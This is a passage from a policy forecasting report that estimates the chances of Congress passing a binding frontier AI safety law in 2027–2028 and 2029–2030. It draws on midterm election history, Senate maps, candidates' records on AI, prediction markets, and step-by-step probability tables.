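| Cybersecurity bill | Chamber of Commerce opposed | Not a main dispute |
| Privacy bills, 2022 and 2024 | Split | Displaced most state privacy laws |
| Kids Online Safety Act | Split | Let states go further |

Each of the six laws had the regulated industry's support, followed a costly crisis, or targeted a company under a foreign adversary's control. None of the five failures had any of these advantages. But patterns are easy to find after the fact in so few cases, and the self-driving car and rail safety bills show that industry support or a disaster may not be enough.

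A frontier AI bill has partial industry support, since some large developers would accept disclosure and auditing but the wider industry remains divided. The Hugging Face break-in did not cause the kind of public losses that followed Enron or the 2008 crash. Frontier developers are mostly American companies, so sponsors cannot use the foreign-control argument that helped pass the TikTok law.

In its treatment of state law, the July FRONTIER Act is more like the bills that passed than those that failed. None of the laws compared here displaced state rules as broadly as the privacy bills would have, and the July text covers only three subjects. Trahan's floor would be closer to Dodd–Frank, which kept stricter state protections but passed with almost no Republican votes.

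A frontier AI bill most clearly lacks the president's support, which all six laws had by the final vote. But the climate, cybersecurity and children's safety bills also had that support and still failed. All five failed bills failed in Congress, three of them because leaders in one chamber would not schedule a vote or could not find enough votes to justify one. A frontier AI bill could therefore fail in Congress even if Trump promised to sign it.

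## Who is likely to govern in 2029, and for how long?

Democrats have about a 54% chance of holding the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2029. Republicans have about a 4% chance, which leaves 42% for divided government. Full control would probably last only two years, because every unified government since 1993 that reached a midterm election lost at least one chamber in it. A new government is unlikely to take up frontier AI early unless Congress has already passed a bill that Trump vetoed.

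### The midterm record since 1934

The president's party lost House seats in 20 of the 23 midterms from 1934 to 2022, and Senate seats in 15. On average it lost 27 seats in the House and three in the Senate. The table gives the change for the president's party each time.

| Midterm | House | Senate | Midterm | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934, Roosevelt | +9 | +9 | 1982, Reagan | −26 | 0 |
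| 1938, Roosevelt | −72 | −7 | 1986, Reagan | −5 | −8 |
| 1942, Roosevelt | −45 | −8 | 1990, G. H. W. Bush | −8 | −1 |
| 1946, Truman | −54 | −11 | 1994, Clinton | −54 | −8 |
| 1950, Truman | −28 | −5 | 1998, Clinton | +4 | 0 |
| 1954, Eisenhower | −18 | −2 | 2002, G. W. Bush | +8 | +2 |
| 1958, Eisenhower | −48 | −13 | 2006, G. W. Bush | −32 | −6 |
| 1962, Kennedy | −4 | +4 | 2010, Obama | −63 | −6 |
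| 1966, Johnson | −47 | −3 | 2014, Obama | −13 | −9 |
| 1970, Nixon | −12 | +2 | 2018, Trump | −41 | +2 |
| 1974, Ford | −48 | −4 | 2022, Biden | −9 | +1 |
| 1978, Carter | −15 | −2 | 2026, Trump | −45 to −47 | −9 |

Counts of the seats a party gains or loses differ by a few seats depending on whether they compare the result with the last election or with what the party held just before the vote. For 2002, Smithsonian Magazine's *Top 10 Historic Midterm Elections* gives Republicans a gain of six House seats rather than eight.

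All three exceptions in the House came in unusual years. In 1934, Franklin Roosevelt was fighting the Depression with programs that most voters liked. In 1998, the economy was strong and House Republicans were trying to impeach Bill Clinton. The 2002 election came a year after the September 11 attacks.

The Republican loss in 2026 was among the largest midterm losses, and only 1946 and 1958 were worse for the president's party in both chambers. Senate results usually depend on which third of the seats is up, which is why Republicans under Trump could gain two Senate seats in 2018 while losing 41 in the House. But in 2026 they lost Senate seats even in Kansas, Mississippi and Texas.

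### Why the president's party loses

Angus Campbell's *Surge and Decline* (1960) traced the midterm losses of the president's party to the presidential election two years earlier. An exciting presidential race brings out people who seldom vote and persuades some of the losing party's supporters to cross over. Both groups help the winner's candidates for Congress. At the midterm, the occasional voters stay home and the defectors return to their party.

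By that reasoning, a party that won narrowly should lose few seats at the next midterm. Trump won the 2024 popular vote by about a point and a half, and Republicans won two fewer House seats than in 2022. Campbell's theory therefore predicted a small loss in 2026, but the predicted size was badly wrong.

Edward Tufte's *Determinants of the Outcomes of Midterm Congressional Elections* (1975) treated the midterm as a referendum on the president and the economy. Tufte studied eight midterms between 1938 and 1970 and predicted the House vote from the president's approval rating and the change in real income over the previous year. A ten-point increase in approval was associated with about 1.3 more points of the national vote for the president's party. The predictions fit closely, although eight elections are very few to test two causes.

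A referendum theory predicted a heavy Republican loss in 2026, and the exit polls support it. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reports that most voters said inflation had been a hardship, and that those who thought the economy was bad backed Democrats. International Business Times' *Democrats Flip House and Senate in 2026 Midterms* (2026) describes a separate exit poll in which a substantial share of voters wanted to express dissatisfaction with Trump's administration. These polls can't fully separate the effect of the economy from that of dissatisfaction with the administration, because people who dislike a president are also more likely to say the economy is bad.

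The referendum theory explains midterm losses under popular presidents less well. Ronald Reagan's approval was above 60% in the fall of 1986, yet his party lost eight Senate seats. In *The Puzzle of Midterm Loss*, Robert Erikson (1988) found that a party loses votes at the midterm because it holds the White House, even after accounting for how well it did two years earlier. He called this a presidential penalty.

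Alberto Alesina and Howard Rosenthal's *Partisan Politics, Divided Government, and the Economy* (1995) explains the midterm penalty as balancing. In their account, voters whose views fall between the two parties want policy to end up in the middle. When these voters choose a president and a Congress in the same election, they can't be sure who will win the presidency. At the midterm they know, so they can vote for the party out of the White House to pull policy back.

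Balancing correctly predicted a Republican loss in 2026, because Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. It explains the size of the loss less well, because moderates who only wanted a check on Trump needed Democrats to win just one chamber, and Democrats won both. The Rio Times' *Traders Eye 14 to 16 Point Democratic Win* (2026) reported on November 9 that two prediction markets put the chance of a Democratic margin of 14 to 16 points in the national House vote at 81% and 82%. The margin in 2018 was 8.6 points. There was no official national count yet, and voters can't coordinate to stop at a modest correction. Still, a margin that large looks much more like the result of anger than of deliberate balancing.

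The theories also imply different results for the 2030 midterms. If midterms are a referendum on the president, a new president with a good economy could limit their party's losses. If voters also use midterms to balance the president's party, a party that won the presidency and both chambers in 2028 would lose some seats however well it governed.

### How long unified governments last

| Unified control | President | Length | How it ended |
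|---|---|---|---|
| January 1993 to January 1995 | Clinton, Democrat | 2 years | Lost both chambers in 1994 |
| January to June 2001 | G. W. Bush, Republican | 4.5 months | One Republican senator left the party |
| January 2003 to January 2007 | G. W. Bush, Republican | 4 years | Lost both chambers in 2006 |
| January 2009 to January 2011 | Obama, Democrat | 2 years | Lost the House in 2010 |
| January 2017 to January 2019 | Trump, Republican | 2 years | Lost the House in 2018 |
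| January 2021 to January 2023 | Biden, Democrat | 2 years | Lost the House in 2022 |
| January 2025 to January 2027 | Trump, Republican | 2 years | Lost both chambers in 2026 |

Five of the seven lasted two years. The one that lasted four began just after a midterm, so the next election it faced was a presidential one. A government elected in November 2028 will face a midterm first, in November 2030.

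If the new president's party also wins Congress, it will control both for 713 days, from January 20, 2029 to January 3, 2031. It will have less time than that to legislate, since members spend much of the second summer and fall campaigning. Biden signed his main climate law, one of the later partisan successes in the table, in August of his second year. An AI bill still in committee in the spring of 2030 would be late, although Congress could still pass it in the weeks after that year's election.

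Democrats might keep the House longer than usual because they will start with so many seats. Since 1954, eleven midterms have followed a change of party in the White House. The table compares the losses in those midterms with three possible Democratic majorities after 2028.

| Democratic House seats after 2028 | Loss that would end the majority | How often the president's party lost that many |
|---|---|---|
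| 260 | 43 | 3 of 11 (27%) |
| 240 | 23 | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| 225 | 8 | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The top row of the table is too optimistic, because a bigger majority includes more members from districts that usually vote for the other party. Democrats held 258 House seats before the 1994 midterm and 256 before the 2010 one, and lost the House both times. The table suggests that a Democratic majority of 240 would have a slightly better than even chance of surviving 2030, but no unified government has survived a midterm in the past three decades. A fair compromise is a one-in-three chance that Democratic control beginning in 2029 would last beyond January 2031.

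### The seats up in 2028

Thirty-five Senate seats will be up in 2028, 19 of them Republican and 16 Democratic, including a special election for Marsha Blackburn's seat in Tennessee. Minnesota will vote in 2027 to replace Amy Klobuchar, who is leaving to become governor. Her departure also removes the only Democrat from the Thune–Cruz talks on frontier AI. Democrats should hold her seat, which would leave them with 56 seats.

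Republicans would then need a net gain of seven seats, or six if they also won the vice presidency. AMAC's *GOP's Steep Path to Senate Control in 2028* (2026), from a conservative advocacy group, lists eleven competitive races:

- Republicans are defending Alaska, Iowa, Kansas, North Carolina and Wisconsin.
- Democrats are defending Arizona, Georgia, Nevada, New Hampshire, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

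Winning all eleven would give Republicans 50 seats. AMAC calls that short of a majority, but a Republican vice president could break ties. Losing even one would leave Democrats in control of the Senate, unless Republicans won a seat that looks safe for Democrats today. Such upsets happen. Of the nine seats that Democrats gained in 2026, forecasters had rated five as safe for Republicans two years before the election.

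In *The New Shape of the Senate*, Kondik (2026) counts 18 Democratic senators from states Trump won in 2024 and no Republican senators from states Kamala Harris won. He thinks Republicans may need several elections to regain the chamber. The Senate election calendar is part of the reason.

| Next election | Democratic seats in states Trump won in 2024 |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 5: Arizona, Georgia, Nevada, Ohio, Pennsylvania |
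| 2030 | 4: Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Wisconsin |
| 2032 | 9: Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Michigan, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina, Texas |

Half of the vulnerable Democratic senators don't face voters until 2032. The day after the election, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that his party "might not have a shot at Senate control until 2032," in a post reproduced in Townhall's *Ron DeSantis Surges in Prediction Markets As 2028 Presidential Contender* (2026). DeSantis may run for president and benefits from describing the damage under Trump as severe, but the list of seats supports his claim.

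The same map gives Democrats a small chance of reaching 60 senators, enough to end a filibuster on their own. They would have to hold all their seats and win four of the five vulnerable Republican ones. They won Senate races in four of those five states in 2026, but that was an unusually good year for them. If a Democrat wins the presidency, the chance of 60 seats is perhaps 10%.

Republicans need to gain 43 to 45 House seats, more than any party has gained in a presidential year since 1948. The largest gains since then were 37 seats for Democrats in 1964 and 34 for Republicans in 1980. But the 1948 election should worry Democrats, because Harry Truman's party had lost Congress in 1946 and then won it back with 75 more House seats.

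### The presidency

Prediction markets favored Democrats for the presidency just after the midterms, but not heavily. Semana's *Así están las encuestas para la presidencia en Estados Unidos* gives the Polymarket and Kalshi prices for November 4, 2026.

| Candidate | Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Ossoff, Democratic senator from Georgia | 18% | 19% |
| JD Vance, Republican vice president | 17% | 15% |
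| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Democratic representative from New York | 13% | 12% |
| Marco Rubio, Republican secretary of state | 9% | 12% |
| Gavin Newsom, Democratic governor of California | 8% | 10% |

The three Democrats have a combined 39% chance on Polymarket and 41% on Kalshi, and the two Republicans have 26% and 27%. If the remaining probability splits between the parties in the same proportion, a Democrat has about a 60% chance of winning (39 ÷ 65, or 41 ÷ 68).

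These prices are a rough guide at best. DeSantis traded below 5% for the Republican nomination on November 1 and at 19% on Kalshi three days later, Townhall reports. Markets were also only moderately accurate on the midterms. Polymarket's *2026 Midterm Elections predictions & odds* put a Democratic Senate at 53% on September 1. *Prediction Markets on the Congressional Balance of Power Odds* (Chinn, 2026) reports odds of about 3 to 1 that Democrats would win both chambers on the eve of the vote. Both prices favored the winning party, but traders didn't expect it to hold close to 56 Senate seats.

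History gives some reason to go higher than 60%. Since 1952, the party out of power has won seven of the eight presidential elections in which the sitting president was not on the ballot. But in nearly all of those elections, the president's party had held the White House for at least eight years, and by 2029 Republicans will have held it for four.

Democrats also have more states to compete in. The L.A. Times column *Give thanks for the wide-open possibilities* (2026) points out that the seven closest states of 2024 all elected Democrats to statewide office in 2026, as did Texas, which has 40 electoral votes. Alex Keyssar of the Harvard Kennedy School says in the L.A. Times' *Midterm results could shape 2028 presidential dialogue* (2026) that Republicans can feel secure about fewer states than before.

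But midterm results are a weak guide to the next presidential race. Clinton and Obama both won reelection two years after their party lost more than 50 House seats. By 2028, voters may blame a Democratic Congress for some of their problems. Trump will not be the main issue, and the Iran war may not be either. Sixty percent remains a reasonable estimate for now.

### Why the three contests move together

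The results of the presidential, House and Senate elections are correlated, because the same voters fill in all three parts of the ballot on the same day and most of them choose one party throughout. Multiplying a party's separate chances of winning each would therefore give the wrong odds of unified or divided government.

If Republicans had an even chance in each of the eleven competitive Senate races and the races were independent, they would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of winning them all. The real chance is far higher, because a recession or a war under a Democratic Congress could push all eleven races the same way.

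The White House has changed parties six times since 1992, and each time the new president's party began with control of both chambers of Congress. The winner's party lost House seats in only six of the 27 presidential elections from 1920 to 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Results of U.S. House elections in presidential election years, 1920-2024*.

Balancing works in the other direction, toward divided government, but more weakly. If polls in October 2028 show a Democrat far ahead for president, some moderates may vote for a Republican House candidate to limit what the new president can do.

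A better method is to estimate Congress separately for each presidential winner. The figures below are judgments based on the seats and the record above.

| If the presidency goes to a | Democratic House | Democratic Senate | President's party wins both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 91% | 98% | 90% |
| Republican | 60% | 88% | 10% |

A Republican victory would mean that many voters had returned to the party since 2026, so the House is competitive in the second row. The Senate would still be difficult for Republicans, because they would have to win nearly every close race.

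Democrats then have a 54% chance of unified government (0.60 × 0.90), and Republicans have 4% (0.40 × 0.10). The next table compares these figures with the results of multiplying each party's overall chances of winning the three contests.

| Control in 2029 | Multiplying as if independent | Allowing for the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic, unified | 44% | 54% |
| Republican, unified | Under 1% | 4% |
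| Divided | 55% | 42% |

The 42% chance of divided government combines a 36% chance of a Republican president facing at least one Democratic chamber and a 6% chance of a Democratic president without full control of Congress.

Readers who disagree with the market can substitute their own estimate of the chance of a Democratic president. At 50%, the probabilities of the three outcomes become 45%, 5% and 50%. At 70%, they become 63%, 3% and 34%.

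### What the likely candidates have said and done about AI

No prospective presidential candidate had a full campaign platform in early December 2026, because candidates usually form exploratory committees soon after a midterm and announce in the new year. Their records are the best available guide to their positions.

**Gavin Newsom** has the longest record on frontier model regulation of any leading candidate. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder disclosure law that several federal drafts now copy. As president, he would presumably accept a federal version of SB 53, but his veto suggests that he would be harder to persuade to support government authority to halt models.

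**Jon Ossoff** chaired a Senate hearing on AI and human rights in 2023. He also voted to remove the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but so did 98 other senators, so the vote is weak evidence of his views on AI regulation. **Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez** led the House version of a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

Two other Democrats made early moves toward running. Allies of Representative Ro Khanna, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, started a fundraising committee two days after the midterms. In 2024 Khanna joined other California House Democrats in urging Newsom to veto SB 1047. JB Pritzker published recommendations for the new Congress the week of the election. Illinois enacted its own frontier AI law while he was governor.

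Among Republicans, **JD Vance** is the leading candidate and probably the least favorable to a safety statute. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, he warned that too much regulation could kill the industry and said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. But he spoke as Trump's vice president, and he has already broken with Trump once, by blaming the midterm losses on the war in Iran.

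**Ron DeSantis** has defended the states' right to regulate AI, even while Trump was trying to stop them from doing so. In December 2025 he proposed Florida rules on chatbots, children's safety and data centers. None of these would impose a frontier safety duty. But as president, he might accept a federal law that left stricter state rules in place, which would remove one of the main obstacles to a deal. As a senator, **Marco Rubio** worked mainly on limiting technology sales to China. Ted Cruz, if he ran, would be the only Republican in the field who has negotiated over a federal power to block a frontier model.

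Whom the parties nominate could therefore matter as much as which party wins. A Democrat with Newsom's position might be satisfied with disclosure, while some Republicans would be more open to a bargain than Vance. These records predate the security incidents of 2026, and candidates may take firmer positions once they are asked about AI in debates.

### What new governments pass first

New unified governments nearly always begin with taxes, spending or an economic emergency. The table lists the first major laws of each unified government since 1993.

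| Government | First major laws | Time after taking control |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton, 1993 | Family and medical leave; a deficit-cutting budget | 16 days; 7 months |
| Bush, 2001 | Tax cuts | 5 months |
| Bush, 2003 | Tax cuts | 5 months |
| Obama, 2009 | Easier lawsuits over unequal pay; economic stimulus | 9 days; 4 weeks |
| Trump, 2017 | Tax cuts, after a failed attempt to repeal Obama's health law | 11 months |
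| Biden, 2021 | Covid relief | 7 weeks |
| Trump, 2025 | Detention of immigrants charged with certain crimes; taxes and spending | 9 days; 5 months |

Congress finished the 2001 tax cuts in late May, just before Bush's party lost the Senate, and he signed them the day after the loss.

None of these governments began by regulating a new technology. But some of the fastest laws were bills that the same party had already passed in Congress under the previous president. George H. W. Bush vetoed family leave twice before Clinton signed it. George W. Bush vetoed an expansion of children's health insurance twice in 2007, and Obama signed an expansion two weeks after taking office. The bills needed little new drafting, most of the party had already voted for them, and the vetoes had made them well known.

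A frontier AI bill could move quickly in 2029 in the same way. If Democrats send Trump a bill in 2028 and he vetoes it, their nominee can promise to sign it, and the new Congress can bring it up within weeks. A bill that stalls in a Senate committee would have none of those advantages. Supporters of a strict bill therefore have a reason to seek a vote in 2027–2028 even when they expect to lose, although a campaign fight over the bill could also alienate the Republican senators they would need later.

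Any AI bill that Trump vetoes will be one of many. House Democrats plan to spend their first 100 days in 2027 on living costs, including health care, and on investigating the administration. In an interview after the election, Hakeem Jeffries said voters would punish inaction on affordability, health care and immigration. Tom Suozzi, a centrist from New York, told reporters that House Democrats should spend three-quarters of their time on affordability and the rest on accountability. CBS News mentions no AI bill among the majority's first plans. If Trump vetoes most of this agenda, Democrats will have two years of blocked bills when he leaves office.

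### Frontier AI under each outcome

A unified Democratic government would probably use the one or two laws it can pass on its own votes for health coverage and taxes. An AI bill has better prospects as bipartisan legislation, because it then competes only for committee time and a week or two on the Senate floor. Most of the committees that would write it don't handle taxes or health.

That points to late 2029 or the first half of 2030. Obama's financial reform took 18 months to pass, even after a crash, while the tobacco bill he inherited took five. Democrats who want an AI statute early would need a finished text before January 2029 and a president who had campaigned on it. Ending the filibuster to pass other bills, or winning 60 seats, would reduce the competition for floor time and make it easier to get enough votes.

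A unified Republican government would be more interested in displacing state law than in imposing safety duties. With 50 or 51 senators, it would still need nine or ten Democrats to end a filibuster, so it could not easily displace state rules without offering something in return. George W. Bush's government made a similar bargain in 2003. California had passed a strict law against unsolicited commercial email, due to take effect on January 1, 2004. In December 2003, Congress passed a weaker federal law with almost no opposition. It displaced most of the state rules before California's took effect, but it also put enforceable duties on senders. A Republican frontier AI law might look similar, with modest disclosure duties and broad preemption, but Democrats would be much more suspicious of the trade today.

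If a Republican president faces a Democratic Congress, the votes in 2029 will look much like those of 2027. The main change would be who holds the veto. A new president would not have to retract Trump's claim that AI danger is a hoax, and might want an early agreement with the other party. Vance would start out hostile, and DeSantis or Cruz more flexible.

A Democratic president whose party doesn't control both chambers is unlikely (6%), but this outcome might leave a surprising amount of room for AI legislation. The party's health and tax bills could not pass Congress, so leaders looking for something to pass would turn to the few subjects on which Republicans had already sponsored bills, including frontier AI.

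## What probability does the evidence support?

Congress has about a 20% chance of enacting a binding frontier AI statute in 2027–2028. If it doesn't, the chance in 2029–2030 is about 30%. A law that includes authority to halt is less likely, at about 5% in the first period and 10% in the second. The main prediction markets and forecasting sites cover related questions but not this one, so these estimates come from breaking the path to a law into steps and judging each step from past Congresses and the positions of current lawmakers.

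### Existing forecasts

On June 3, 2026, Kalshi traders put the chance of a federal AI law by January 1, 2027 at 17%, according to ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?*, which also reproduces the contract's rules. A similar Polymarket contract on an AI safety bill stood at 9% that day, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* Both contracts count only certain restrictions, such as banning a model, limiting how companies train it or barring some of its uses. Polymarket also counts a requirement for human oversight. A law that required only safety plans, audits and incident reports would probably not count under either contract, while a ban on using chatbots for one kind of customer service could count under both without addressing frontier safety.

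Traders have bet very little money in these markets. They had put about $7,100 into the Kalshi contract in total, and $31 in the previous day. Polymarket's contract had drawn $99,000, but Orrery's *The market moved* recorded a seven-point fall in one day, to 23%, on a reported volume of about $150. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), a report on midterm betting, warns that small bets can move the odds in markets this thin.

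Metaculus, where people forecast without staking money, has larger crowds. In late July 2026, 820 forecasters there gave a 21% chance on *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, which covers 2026. The rules appear in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a copy of the question on a play-money betting site. A requirement counts if it is meant to prevent harm and applies to a model because of its general capability. The question fits disclosure duties well, since risk assessments, safety evaluations and incident reports would all qualify, but an executive order would count as well as a statute.

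Another Metaculus question has a deadline close to the end of the 120th Congress. It is whether a "federal law, regulation, or executive order mandating safety checks for AI models" will take effect or be adopted before January 20, 2029, as quoted in Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). The forecast was 25% in October 2025, according to a page by the Metaculus user sandman (2025). It was back at 35% in June 2026, according to the list of related questions on Metaculus' *Will global-catastrophic-risk-focused evaluation of certain AI systems by accredited bodies become mandatory*.

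The closest question on authority to halt is Metaculus' *Will the United States government have formal veto power* (2025), which covers the deployment of frontier AI before 2028. Its forecast rose from 10% in 2025 to 30% in June 2026. *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, by will_aldred and Lawrence, covers laws passed before 2030, and its forecasts have stayed above 80%.

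The forecasting question closest to the test used here, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, expired at the end of 2025. It required an Act of Congress with binding requirements aimed specifically at AI and excluded executive orders, but it covered all AI systems, not only frontier models.

| Question | Deadline | Forecast | Participation | Match with the test used here |
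|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, AI regulation | January 1, 2027 | 17%, June 2026 | $7,100 | Poor: omits disclosure duties, includes limits on ordinary uses |
| Polymarket, AI safety bill | December 31, 2026 | 9%, June 2026 | $99,000 | Poor, for the same reasons |
| Metaculus, safety statute or order | End of 2026 | 21%, July 2026 | 820 forecasters | Right duties, but executive orders count |
| Metaculus, safety checks | January 20, 2029 | 35%, June 2026 | 167 forecasters | Right period, but orders and regulations count |
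| Metaculus, veto on deployment | December 31, 2027 | 30%, June 2026 | 99 forecasters | Near authority to halt, but does not specify a statute |
| Metaculus, AI cybersecurity law | Before 2030 | 85%, June 2026 | 59 forecasters | Requires legislation, but covers only security |
| Metaculus, accredited evaluations | Before 2035 | 45%, June 2026 | 34 forecasters | Similar to outside audits, but a much longer period |
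| RAND Forecasting Initiative, AI legislation | End of 2025 | 1% at close | Crowd average | Closest wording, but expired |

The 85% forecast for a cybersecurity law seems to contradict an estimate of 20%, since a law that fined frontier developers for failing to protect their models would meet this report's test. But a general security law that mentioned AI might satisfy the forecasters' question, and their question allows an extra year. The forecast also fits badly with others on the same site, which give only a 33% chance that the government will keep a list of AI safety incidents by 2030 and a 75% chance that a company will release a frontier model in 2029 without outside evaluation. The 85% forecast still deserves some weight as a sign that a narrow security duty could pass more easily than a broad safety law.

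Manifold's smaller markets are less useful. *When will a national law be in force in the US*, on which four people had traded, put the chance of a law requiring safety evaluation or licensing at 69% before January 2029 but 66% before January 2030, even though the chance can't fall as the deadline moves later. *Will federal legislation pre-empt CA SB 53 by Nov 2028?* covers almost exactly the deal under discussion in Congress, but its 50% price comes from one trader.

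Manifold markets with more traders had lower odds of the outgoing Congress acting. *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 24% with 13 traders, and in *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law*, the odds of restrictions on models above a certain size or amount of computing were 26%.

Forecasters who bet against a federal law have been right so far. In 2023, an author at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, publicly bet that Congress would pass major AI regulation by the end of 2024. Congress put no safety duties on frontier developers in that time. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* records that Polymarket's contract for 2025 also resolved to "No." That record should lower expectations for any new bill, but it all predates the 2026 incidents and the Democratic victory.

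### What lawyers and policy analysts expect

Law firms expect a lot of activity in Congress but are cautious about predicting new laws. WilmerHale predicts bills on frontier safety, incident reporting and kill switches, and tells companies to plan for federal rules that add to state laws. Crowell & Moring sees openings for legislation where the parties already agree but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government. The National Law Review expects frontier safety legislation to gain "real momentum" but says many proposals may not become law before the 2028 election. It considers hearings and targeted measures the most likely results.

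None of these forecasts includes a number, and "real momentum" could describe a bill with a 10% or a 60% chance of enactment. Law firms also have a commercial reason to tell clients to prepare for new rules, so their doubts about enactment are more informative than their predictions of activity.

An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supported the bipartisan bills but warned that the fight over preemption could stop them. The closest thing to an expert survey is an early two-day workshop by Metaculus, where experienced forecasters and policy specialists thought meaningful U.S. action on AI before 2027 was unlikely.

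### The rest of the old Congress

The outgoing Congress has about a 1% chance of enacting a binding frontier AI statute before January 3, with a range of 0.2% to 3%. For authority to halt, the central estimate is 0.2%, with a range of 0.1% to 1%.

The FRONTIER Act had gained 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring, but no committee had approved it by early December. Before the election, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the chance of AI safety legislation passing by then might be remote. The only realistic way left to pass a statute is to add a short provision to the defense or spending bill, and chip exports already dominate that negotiation.

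Polymarket's June price of 9% gives a rough check. If that probability were spread evenly over the 211 days that remained, the last 30 days would account for about 1.3 percentage points.

### 2027–2028: three routes to a law

A statute could pass in three ways. Trump could sign a standalone bill, Congress could override his veto, or negotiators could attach the statute to a must-pass bill. Each route has several steps, and multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the route's probability only if each is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

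Suppose a bill has to clear four steps, each with a 60% chance. If the steps are independent, the bill has a 13% chance of becoming law (0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.60). But in practice the steps are connected, because Trump is more likely to sign a bill that attracts Republican senators. If clearing the first step raised the chance of each later one to 80%, the bill's chance would be 31% (0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80).

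The inputs below are this report's judgments, and each assumes that the earlier steps on the same route have happened. The inputs for the must-pass route also assume that no standalone bill has become law. Each cell gives the low, central and high values.

| Step | Any binding statute | Authority to halt | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passes a bill | 60 / 80 / 90% | 30 / 50 / 75% | Democrats need no Republican votes, but Curry and Lee found that majorities got nothing on 49% of their priorities |
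| Senate passes the same text | 8 / 20 / 35% | 4 / 12 / 25% | Four Republicans have backed or negotiated binding duties, but only Thune and Cruz have negotiated over a power to block |
| Trump signs it | 30 / 55 / 75% | 20 / 40 / 60% | He signed the bipartisan permitting law but also promised vetoes |
| Congress overrides a veto | 2 / 7 / 19% | 2 / 7 / 19% | 7% of all returned vetoes failed, and 19% of those by Nixon, Ford and the elder Bush |
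| Negotiators keep the duty in a must-pass bill | 4 / 12 / 25% | 0.5 / 3 / 8% | Cyber incident reporting passed this way in 2022, but negotiators dropped two AI measures in 2025 |
| The must-pass bill becomes law | 90 / 95 / 99% | 90 / 95 / 99% | Congress overrode Trump's 2020 veto of the defense bill |

The House and Senate inputs imply a 16% chance that a standalone bill passes Congress (0.80 × 0.20). The 12% for the must-pass route covers every opportunity over two years, and is equivalent to about a 3% chance in each of four bills, such as two defense authorizations and two large spending packages. Together, these inputs imply about a 26% chance that Congress passes binding duties in some form, close to the 25% per-Congress success rate of comparable efforts. The possibility of a veto lowers this estimate.

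The estimated chance that Trump signs is 55%, despite his promise to be "Mr. Veto," because it applies only to a bill that has already won at least a few Republican senators, probably with help from Thune or Cruz. He would be much less likely to sign the average Democratic AI bill.

The next table uses the inputs to estimate the probability of a binding statute of any kind. The calculation for the last route starts with the share of cases in which no standalone bill has become law, to avoid counting any statute twice.

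| Route | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed as its own bill | 0.60 × 0.08 × 0.30 = 1.4% | 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.55 = 8.8% | 0.90 × 0.35 × 0.75 = 23.6% |
| Enacted over a veto | 0.60 × 0.08 × 0.70 × 0.02 = 0.1% | 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.45 × 0.07 = 0.5% | 0.90 × 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.19 = 1.5% |
| Attached to a must-pass bill | 0.985 × 0.04 × 0.90 = 3.5% | 0.907 × 0.12 × 0.95 = 10.3% | 0.749 × 0.25 × 0.99 = 18.5% |
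| **Total** | **5%** | **20%** | **44%** |

A binding statute is slightly more likely to pass as part of a must-pass bill than as a standalone bill that Trump signs, even though ten of the eleven comparable efforts relied mainly on bills about their own subject. Those eleven probably leave out some modest duties that Congress passed inside spending bills. Trump would also have less reason to reject a must-pass bill he wants over a few pages on incident reports. The possibility of a veto override adds almost nothing to the overall probability.

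Metaculus's 35% forecast for safety checks by January 2029 is compatible with a 20% chance that Congress passes a statute, because an executive order or regulation could also impose the checks. If there is a 19% chance of that happening when Congress does not pass a statute, the combined chance is about 35% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.19).

Authority to halt has a lower chance at nearly every step.

| Route | Low | Central | High |
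|---|---|---|---|
| Signed as its own bill | 0.30 × 0.04 × 0.20 = 0.24% | 0.50 × 0.12 × 0.40 = 2.4% | 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 11.3% |
| Enacted over a veto | 0.30 × 0.04 × 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.02% | 0.50 × 0.12 × 0.60 × 0.07 = 0.3% | 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.19 = 1.4% |
| Attached to a must-pass bill | 0.997 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 0.45% | 0.973 × 0.03 × 0.95 = 2.8% | 0.873 × 0.08 × 0.99 = 6.9% |
| **Total** | **0.7%** | **5%** | **20%** |

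The central 5% is far below the 30% that Metaculus forecasters gave to a government veto on deployment, even though their deadline is a year earlier. Much of the gap probably reflects the chance of executive action, which would not be an Act of Congress. In May 2026, a trader on the Manifold copy of the 2026 question cited reports that the White House was studying an order to vet models before release. The order Trump signed left those reviews voluntary, but a later one could be stricter. The high column suits readers who think the forecasters were mostly predicting legislation.

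### 2029–2030: a sum over possible governments

For the 121st Congress, the calculation multiplies the chance of each type of government by the chance that it would enact a statute, then adds the results. The chances of a statute assume that Congress hasn't already passed one.

In the central case, a unified Democratic government has a 40% chance of enacting a binding statute. With a president willing to sign, the House might have a 90% chance of passing a bill and the Senate 30%, which gives 27%. If that failed, an 18% chance of enacting the statute through a must-pass bill would add 13 points (0.73 × 0.18).

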